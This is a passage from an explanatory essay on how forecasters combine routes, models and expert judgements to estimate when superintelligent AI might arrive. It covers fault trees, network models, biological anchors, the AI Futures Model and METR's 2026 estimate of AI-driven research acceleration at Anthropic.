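| Reliable tests of superhuman ability | Recursive improvement, collectives | Pretraining |
| Political permission | All, especially those that need huge data centres | Small, secret or foreign projects |
| No ceiling near the human level | All | None |

A shortage of money would be less damaging than a shortage of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending on computing stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a $1 billion computing job to about $250,000 in six years. A funding freeze would therefore probably delay a large collective of AIs without ruling it out. Genewein and colleagues think money could be a major bottleneck if progress relies on scaling alone, but a marginal one if new algorithms drive it.

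But if a war stopped the production of advanced chips, even progress on algorithms would slow, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Brain emulation also needs powerful computers. The only routes in Bostrom's list that clearly don't depend on advanced chips are the biological and organisational ones, which don't lead directly to superintelligent AI.

Political permission is harder to assign to particular routes, because what a restriction blocks depends on the rule. A limit on the size of training runs would restrict scaling most and leave room for research on algorithms. A ban in one country might only move the work to another with weaker oversight. Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments will manage to coordinate worldwide, and think military and economic competition may override the pressure to slow down. They also describe how a serious accident, or even a credible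 near miss, could make further scaling commercially as well as politically infeasible, in which case permission and funding could disappear at about the same time.

If every route needs the same two conditions, the chance that any route succeeds can't be higher than the chance that both conditions hold. If there is an 80% chance that governments give permission, and a 75% chance of enough chips and money given permission, that ceiling is again 60%. Because the 75% assumes permission, it has to allow for investors being more willing to pay once governments approve.

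The last condition in the table comes in several versions. Barrett and Baum cite Bringsjord and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that people may never manage to build human-level AI, and that such an AI might be unable to improve itself into a superintelligence. In a weaker version, the abstraction barrier keeps single AIs near the human level, while a collective goes far beyond it. In another, intelligence may have no such ceiling, but many discoveries may have to wait for slow physical experiments. This constraint would affect every route, but it would slow superintelligence in the experimental sciences rather than prevent it.

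The evidence from mathematics makes a general ceiling at the human level hard to believe. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so these results do little to ease the worry about slow experiments.

### When one route helps or pre-empts another

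Routes can also affect each other directly, and Genewein and colleagues expect progress on one to boost the others. This raises the combined probability only when a route helps another without producing superintelligence itself. Once route A has produced superintelligence, any help it gives to B can't change the chance that at least one of them succeeds. But an AI that never becomes superintelligent might still speed up brain research or design a better chip, and the estimates for the other routes should include that possibility.

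Partial success on one route can also hurt the others. If one company comes close to superintelligence and frightens a government into a ban, the ban may apply to every route.

Sometimes one route succeeds before another that depends on the same science. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that work on brain emulation would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's workings without copying a whole brain, so it could use the early results of emulation research. If he is right, much of the money spent on emulation raises the chances of neuromorphic AI instead, and a forecaster who credits the same breakthrough to both routes will overestimate the total probability of superintelligence.

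Failure can be helpful too. Genewein and colleagues think researchers may look for new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling. To allow for all these effects, we can write the rule for two routes as

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(A fails) × P(B, given that A fails).

If route A has a 30% chance of producing superintelligence, route B has a 20% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. If A's failure sends money and talent to B and raises its chance to 25%, the total is 47.5%. If A's failure is mostly evidence that superintelligence is harder than people thought, and B's chance falls to 12%, the total is 38%. Both effects are plausible for scaling and new paradigms, so assuming independence could make the estimate too high or too low.

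Under this rule, a forecaster should ask how likely each route is to work in a world where the routes already counted have failed. If the question is only "How likely is this to work?", people may picture a world where everything is going well.

### Routes as competing rates

All the calculations so far use a single deadline. To get probabilities for many dates, we can give each route a rate, which is its chance of succeeding per year if it hasn't succeeded yet. If the routes are independent, we can add their rates to get the overall rate, which we can't do with their probabilities.

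Suppose the five percentages cover the next ten years and the rates stay constant. A route with probability p then has a rate of −ln(1 − p)/10, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Route | Chance within ten years, ignoring the others | Rate per year | Chance of getting there first within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 0.0357 | 24.1% |
| B | 20% | 0.0223 | 15.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.0105 | 7.1% |
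| D | 10% | 0.0105 | 7.1% |
| E | 5% | 0.0051 | 3.5% |
| All | | 0.0842 | 56.9% |

The chance that at least one route succeeds within t years is 1 − e^(−0.0842t), which again gives 57% for ten years. Each route's chance of succeeding first within ten years is its share of the total rate multiplied by 57%.

Route A's figure in the last column is only 24% because in some futures another route produces superintelligence first. This makes "30% for route A" ambiguous in a second way. A forecaster who meant a 30% chance that A would succeed if nothing else did should combine the routes as above. One who meant a 30% chance that A would be the *first* to produce superintelligence should add the five numbers and get 75%, since only one route can be first. People who list routes rarely say which they mean.

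Over twenty years, the figure that assumes independence rises from 57% to 81%. With the shared condition, it rises only from 47% to 57%, because extra time doesn't help if the condition has failed. So a shared condition matters more for distant deadlines than for near ones if its failure is permanent. A ceiling on intelligence would be permanent, but a chip shortage probably wouldn't be, and progress on all the routes could resume after it ended.

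Constant rates are a simplification. The rate for brain emulation is practically zero today and would stay there until scanning and neuroscience had improved enormously. The rate for scaling may be high now and fall if developers run out of data or money. A forecaster can instead choose a rate for each route in each year and add them up, but this requires many more guesses.

### A fault tree for creating superintelligence

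Engineers who analyse the safety of nuclear power plants use fault trees to combine alternatives and requirements in one calculation. A fault tree has the event of interest at the top and the events that could produce it underneath. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

Barrett and Baum used this method in their 2016 model, ASI-PATH. Its top event is a catastrophe, but one part of the tree covers the creation of superintelligence. In that part, an AND gate joins two requirements. People must build a "seed AI", one that can start improving itself, and it must be possible for such self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

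"Seed AI is created" has three branches joined by OR: an AI of novel design, a whole brain emulation, or some other kind. A novel design could be an AGI, a specialist that is poor at most things but excellent at AI research, a neuromorphic AI, or another type. One branch under AGI is a network of AIs that becomes generally intelligent, as if the internet were to "wake up". Brain emulation needs an AND gate because researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model, and run the simulation.

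The five-route example fits this tree if we merge the catch-alls. Suppose the chances are 30% for an AGI, 20% for the specialist, 10% for neuromorphic AI, 10% for brain emulation and 5% for anything else. The figure for emulation could be the product of a 50% chance of scanning, a 40% chance of translation given scanning, and a 50% chance of simulation given both. If the routes are independent, the OR gates give a 57% chance of a seed AI. With a 60% chance that self-improvement can reach superintelligence, the AND gate gives a 34% chance of superintelligence.

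That calculation may count the same obstacle twice. Barrett and Baum also describe the required seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent. On that definition, nobody could build one unless self-improvement could go that far, so the 30%, 20% and so on would already include the 60%. The right answer would then be 47%, without multiplying by 60% again. The diagram is the same either way, so choosing between the two calculations requires checking how the seed AI is defined.

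Even then, the tree doesn't fully cover whether superintelligence will exist, because someone might stop the seed AI from improving itself. ASI-PATH treats such limits separately, as containment. It also leaves out any superintelligence that human researchers build without self-improving AI.

A fault tree can represent branches that depend on the same conditions. Barrett and Baum add boards that review risky research to their tree, and draw a separate arrow from these boards to each type of seed AI because the effect might differ. They suggest that a board could more easily stop a neuromorphic project, which might need a large dedicated team, than a network of AIs that emerged from infrastructure already in use. If so, both routes depend on political permission, but the second depends on it less.

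It can be unclear whether a gate should be AND or OR. In another part of the tree, which concerns making a superintelligence's goals safe, Barrett and Baum label two gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which is right. The choice can affect the result more than any of the individual probabilities. If two independent events each have a 50% chance, the combined probability is 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

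They put no probabilities in the tree because estimating them rigorously would have taken a great deal of research beyond the scope of their paper, and because the field was young and changing. They call estimating the probabilities an important task for the future and say that the uncertainty is a reason to do it carefully. They suggest that in the meantime the tree can help people see which earlier events to watch for.

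This was a reasonable position in 2016, and the structure is useful even without numbers. For example, it shows that someone who thinks self-improvement can't reach superintelligence doesn't need to argue about the types of seed AI.

### Network models

Fault trees are awkward to use when one uncertain fact affects many branches by different amounts. This is easier to handle with a network model, in which each uncertain fact is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first would change the probability of the second.

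*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large network of this kind. The network builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about risks from advanced AI, and its software version accepts probability estimates. The relevant part covers the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the information-processing work that people are paid for. Such AI is much closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

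The network has seven routes to that milestone. Six are specific:

- simulated evolution
- deep learning much like today's
- deep learning combined with hand-built symbolic methods
- designs based on cognitive science
- brain emulation
- neuromorphic AI

The seventh route is a catch-all. Each specific route needs both hardware and software (an AND), and the milestone arrives on the earliest date that any route succeeds (an OR).

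Many of these routes depend on the same conditions. One is how much computing power a single project could afford, which depends on chip prices and budgets. Another is the "hard paths hypothesis", the idea that few training environments naturally lead to general intelligence. If it is true, both simulated evolution and deep learning are less promising.

Software can calculate a probability from such a network by simulation. In one run the computer might draw slow progress in chips, which would delay every route. In the next it might draw fast progress and an easy path to general intelligence, and several routes would succeed early. The share of runs in which at least one route succeeds by 2040 is the probability for that date. The shared nodes determine how likely each combination of routes is to succeed together, so nobody has to estimate this separately.

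The simulation can include only the connections its builders thought of. The MTAIR team gave brain emulation a node for legal and social barriers, because many people find the idea disturbing, but did not give one to deep learning. By late 2026 governments and AI companies were openly discussing whether to slow down AI in general. A model built today would need arrows from that question to nearly every route.

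The MTAIR team also noticed that taking the earliest date can make the combined estimate too early. Suppose two routes would both succeed in 2040, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be five years too early or five years too late. The earlier estimate will be 2035 three times out of four, so it averages 2037.5. With five such routes, the average is close to 2035. An AND has the opposite problem, because it takes the latest date, which tends to be an estimate that is too late. The team left both errors uncorrected because they have opposite effects and it wasn't clear which was larger.

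This applies only to errors in the estimates. If the actual time each route takes could vary independently of the others, having more routes does make an early success more likely, so no correction is needed.

A more serious limitation for studying superintelligence is that the arrows can't form loops. This makes it hard for the network to represent a feedback cycle in which AI speeds up chip design and better chips make better AI possible. One solution is to make a separate copy of every node for each year, so that AI in 2030 affects chips in 2031, which affect AI in 2032. This removes the loop but greatly increases the number of probabilities someone has to supply.

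### Do long lists inflate the estimate?

Long chains of steps can make an estimate too low, and long lists of alternatives can make it too high. The second error is called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. A forecaster who thinks it overconfident to go below 5%, and so assigns 5% to each route, gets 64%.

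A shared condition reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it. If all twenty routes need the same condition, and it has a 60% chance of holding, the true combined probability is 17% and the inflated estimate is 49%.

Few people do this sum explicitly. More often, people say only that the case for superintelligence is "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways. An overestimate is then harder to detect because there are no numbers to dispute.

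One answer to the objection is that a long list does no harm if its entries are right. Also, not every argument from many routes depends on the low-probability ones. In the five-route example, A and B alone give 44% if they are independent and 40% if they share the condition. Removing C, D and E as padding would lower the estimate by only 13 points in the first case and 7 in the second. To lower it much further, a critic would have to show that A or B is less likely than claimed.

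Defenders of long lists can rightly say that sceptics make the same kind of error, but this doesn't help them much, because "no superintelligence" is also a chain of steps in which every route has to fail. Giving a route a 5% chance when the true figure is 1% means giving its failure 95% instead of 99%, which is the reluctance to use extreme probabilities that Yudkowsky complained about. His point about conditioning also applies, since the thirteenth route should look less promising after a dozen others have failed than it did at the start. A forecaster who forgets this will overestimate the total probability of superintelligence.

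*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low estimates, mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are connected, and less because they overlook alternatives. If that is right, the same habit makes estimates that combine several routes too high, because people treat connected routes as independent.

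Most serious estimates contain both chains and lists, so the errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. A tree with many short branches tends to make the estimated probability of superintelligence too high, and a tree with a few long branches tends to make it too low.

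## Weighting rival models of when superintelligence arrives

Forecasters assume that only one of the rival models of when superintelligence will arrive is right, whereas the branches of a fault tree can all succeed. Because they don't know which model is right, they give each one a weight, make the weights add up to 100%, and take the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

### A weighted average of three models

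Suppose a forecaster considers three models. In one, AI soon takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. In another, progress continues at about its recent rate. In the third, AI still needs a discovery that nobody has made. The weights and the probabilities of superintelligence in this example are invented.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
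| Automated research | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Steady trend | 50% | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Missing discovery | 20% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 40% | 68% |

For 2035 the calculation is

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.40.

Mistaking the three models for independent routes would give 1 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.95), or 87%, which is higher than even the most optimistic model allows. An average always lies between the lowest and highest figures, so adding a sceptical model lowers the estimate, whereas adding a route never lowers the combined probability.

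The same idea can appear as a route to superintelligence or as part of a model of when it arrives. "AI improves AI" is a route, and it can succeed alongside scaling. The claim that each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last belongs to a model, and if it is true, any model that assumes the opposite is wrong.

For near deadlines, the average depends almost entirely on the fastest model, which contributes 18 of the 21 percentage points for 2030. Moving ten points of weight from the steady trend to automated research raises the 2030 figure by about a quarter, but raises the 2050 figure only from 68% to 70%. The average should use probabilities rather than dates, because the missing-discovery model may never reach 50%, in which case it has no median date.

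Evidence should change the weights. Suppose the forecaster learns that AI has doubled the speed of AI research. The probability of this happening by now was 40% under the first model, 12% under the second and 10% under the third. Multiplying each model's weight by that probability gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and dividing by their total gives new weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The probability of superintelligence by 2035 rises from 40% to 57.5%, even though none of the models has changed.

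### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". The forecast was for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did but need not be superintelligent. To estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, Cotra weighted six rival hypotheses drawn from biology.

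| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within moments | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same, with feedback after a longer stretch of work | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with feedback after a very long stretch | 15% |
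| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems did over the course of evolution | 10% |
| Unassigned | | 10% |

Cotra's anchors differ widely, from about 10²⁴ calculations for a childhood to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computation required. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the total weight assigned to requirements that someone could afford by then. It reached about 50% in the early 2050s and nearly 80% by 2100. Cotra left 10% of the weight unassigned in case none of the anchors was right. The calculation treated that 10% as no transformative AI in any year, so the forecast could not go above 90%.

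Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. If he was right, changing the weights could not fix the forecast, because all six anchors had the same flaw. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were still useful as rough bounds. For example, evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so engineers probably don't need more computation than evolution used.

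Cotra's forecast has since held up poorly because it underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every two to three years, while Genewein and colleagues now use a threefold improvement every year. Over six years, halving the requirement every two and a half years makes algorithms about 5 times as efficient, while tripling efficiency every year makes them about 730 times as efficient. Cotra assumed similarly slow progress for every anchor, so shifting weight between anchors would not have fixed the mistake. In 2022, she moved her median earlier, to about 2040.

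### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model also estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs, but it bases the estimate on measurements of current AI systems. In the first stage, AI takes over coding at the leading company until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, it improves at "research taste", the judgement needed to choose experiments and learn from them, until it reaches SAR. In the third, automated researchers advance AI to TED-AI and then ASI.

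A computer simulates this many times. For each run, it draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as how quickly research gets harder, then steps forward through time. People and AIs write code, and the code and the supply of chips determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. These lessons make its software more efficient and its next AIs more capable, so the following steps go faster. The dates from all the runs form a probability distribution.

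These dates depend heavily on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original model set this amount from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecaster must then decide what time horizon amounts to full automation. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, this change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The measurements are also noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

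In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Each author weighted the three methods, and the model combined them.

They also published a simple version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so the method predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

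The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value. Starting from 4, the average uplift Anthropic's staff had reported in April, gives September 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest believable value, gives spring 2030.

The three authors' overall forecasts for an Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
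| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They shared a model and nearly all their evidence. They almost agreed on how soon the milestone could come, but they differed by forty years on how late it could come.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

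In November all three authors moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team studied internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

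METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and about 29 a year since October 2025. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

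Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

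METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure against a published curve but can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The same arithmetic shows how much the result depends on METR's two estimates:

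| Total speed of progress | Speed due to AI, if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 times | 2.5 | 1.95 |

A speed-up of 1.7 is larger than it sounds because it applies to overall progress. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, since the company would still have the same number of chips for its experiments. In a reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reaches this speed-up around April 2027. Judging by METR's figures, AI actually reached it five months earlier.

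### Six methods for dating SAR

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
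| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that automation won't speed up progress any further, so it could easily give too late a date. It gives July with fixed inputs and September after allowing for uncertainty about them. Of the two dates in the fourth row, one assumes that employees' reports are accurate and the other that all the meaningful speed-up came in the past year. Davidson's model applies only if better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion. In that case it gives superintelligence in about a year, which requires SAR to arrive before then.

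For the last method, Lifland and colleagues left the AI Futures Model unchanged and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched 1.7. In those runs, AI already tends to have good research taste, matching a median human researcher by September 2026 in the median case. Automation then speeds up progress further, which is why this method gives the earliest date.

Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November must have been below 1.2 in May, and so were climbing more steeply than the runs that meet both conditions. The dates therefore depend on when the acceleration began, which is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. If much of the acceleration had happened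 by then, the climb since has been gentler.

The forecasters put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They did not use a formula to get this range. The simple extrapolations stop at SAR, so for TED-AI the forecasters had to rely much more on the filtered model and their own judgement.

### An outcome with a 4% chance

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times in November. Other well-informed people were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

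Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in the model's inputs and structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AIs just short of the Automated Coder level. This would fit the model's history, because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model, largely because it assumes less speed-up before automation is complete. If METR is right, that revision probably went too far.

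The poor forecast also weakens the filtered result. If the model's structure is at fault, the few runs that reach 1.7 may do so for the wrong reasons and be wrong about what comes next. Filtering can only select from the futures the model can produce. A rival model with a different structure might fit the same evidence and give a much later date.

Filtering on 1.7 also takes METR's estimate as given. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of publishing figures like these if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was lower. (These two numbers are invented.) Someone who fully trusted the August model would start from 4% and reach

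(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25.

They would still think the true figure was three times more likely to be below 1.7 than above it. Adopting 1.7 makes sense only if they trust METR's estimate more than this, or trust the August model less. Either choice is defensible, since METR saw evidence that nobody had when the model was built.

### How much six methods add to one

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because every method except perhaps Davidson's draws on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she too was extrapolating from METR's report. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

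Some arithmetic shows what shared evidence does to an average. If *n* methods each typically miss by σ months, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average typically misses by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Suppose six methods each miss by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average misses by about 5 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average misses by more than 10 months, and adding more methods with the same correlation would never reduce that below 10.

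The August update is a warning against relying too much on agreement between methods that share a model. Its three methods for dating the Automated Coder gave similar answers, which the authors called a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But all three used the same model, which didn't predict the acceleration METR reported. At the time, even Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

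### Evidence from other companies

Data from outside Anthropic would be a better test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that the best AI in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Matching model with model is fairer, but still leaves 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

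This is serious evidence against using benchmark time horizons to date an Automated Coder. It weakens the November update less, since that relies mainly on the pace of progress. An AI that can handle only short tasks might still speed up research a lot if people give it thousands of them. Naam also has little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But if time horizons on real work keep growing slowly, it will be hard to believe that AI is about to run whole research projects alone.

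In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer. His main technical point is that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experimental compute. Using a model by Greenblatt, he estimates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 / 1.24) for AI and everything else.

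Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has almost certainly increased experimental compute faster than before, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. If so, AI would still be the underlying cause, but the added compute matters for extrapolation because a company can't keep doubling its share of a limited supply of chips.

Tadepalli also distrusts employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even if the speed-up were only sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than frontier AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress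 by only 10–12%.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The OpenAI question compares new AI with AI from December 2025, not with working unaided, so the total benefit of AI must be larger than 1.3. But METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, so the gain over a model of about that age is a reasonable guide to what has changed since. The gap between 1.3 and 12 is a good reason to give a low weight to the method that extends employees' reports, although that method already gives the latest of the six dates. Correcting for exaggeration would probably make its date later still.

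Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery, arguing that if AI-driven research were the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Instead, its public models caught up within about six months. He concedes that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains. Mowshowitz agrees with Lifland and colleagues about the direction of the change, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, because small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date.

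A forecaster can accept every date for SAR and still reject the forecast for TED-AI. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines expect the next stage to be slow, because AI would need data from fields where progress is hard to measure and experience is hard to collect.

The 35–65% forecast leaves little room for such a delay. Suppose "probably" means a 70% chance of SAR in 2027. A TED-AI would outperform human researchers at AI research too, so it could hardly arrive before SAR. The forecast then implies a 50–93% chance that if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI follows before the year ends. Someone who accepts the 70% but puts that chance at 20% gets a 14% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Nothing METR measured at Anthropic bears directly on which estimate is right.

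## Asking experts for the numbers

Where forecasters have no measurements, they have to rely on judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts, and doing it carefully can take weeks. Most of the expert forecasts people quote about AI come from online questionnaires, which are much quicker.

### A careful procedure

A government office that wants the probability of superintelligence by 2035 must first decide whom to ask, and this choice may affect the answer more than anything it does later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes two earlier polls. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years of AI research, 100 of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2045 as the date by which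 machines had an even chance of doing Nobel-level research. The questions differed, but so did the audiences, since people who think AGI is unachievable seldom go to AGI conferences. The office should therefore include sceptics, specialists in chips and economics, and forecasters with good general records.

It then has to define the event, including what to assume about a slowdown. One way to test a definition is to describe several imaginary versions of 2035 and see whether the experts agree on which ones contain a superintelligence.

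Before giving real answers, the experts practise on questions whose answers the office already knows. For example, they might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the number of transistors on a particular chip. People usually find that far fewer than 90% of their ranges contain the true value, and they learn to widen them.

Each expert then answers alone and writes down their reasons. If the most famous expert spoke first, the others might just adjust that person's number. The office circulates the reasons, the experts discuss them, and everyone revises in private. Discussion helps most when someone knows a fact that the others lack, such as how far behind schedule a new chip factory is. The office pools the answers into one probability only at the end, and it should publish the separate answers too.

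The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a version of this procedure. A coordinator collects anonymous answers, sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and asks again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But people may move their estimates towards the middle because they are tired of defending an unusual number, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

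The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting exercise in 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. They deliberated in four stages, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. Rewarding reasons makes sense for distant deadlines, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winners.

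Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a method that gives better forecasters more weight. Each expert answers "seed" questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving a low, a middle and a high value for each. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. An expert with a bad enough record gets no weight.

For superintelligence, the seed questions would have to concern near-term AI progress. They might well change the weights, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. But someone good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into whether automated laboratories will produce a superintelligence.

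### The Müller and Bostrom survey

A typical survey leaves out the training, the discussion and the revision. In the best-known early example, a questionnaire from 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040.

The next question is more useful for estimating the probability of superintelligence. Assuming such machines exist, how likely is it that machine intelligence will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 or 30 years? This is close to superintelligence, although surpassing humans in most professions is a lower bar than surpassing them in virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two columns give each group's median answer.

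| Group | Replies | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
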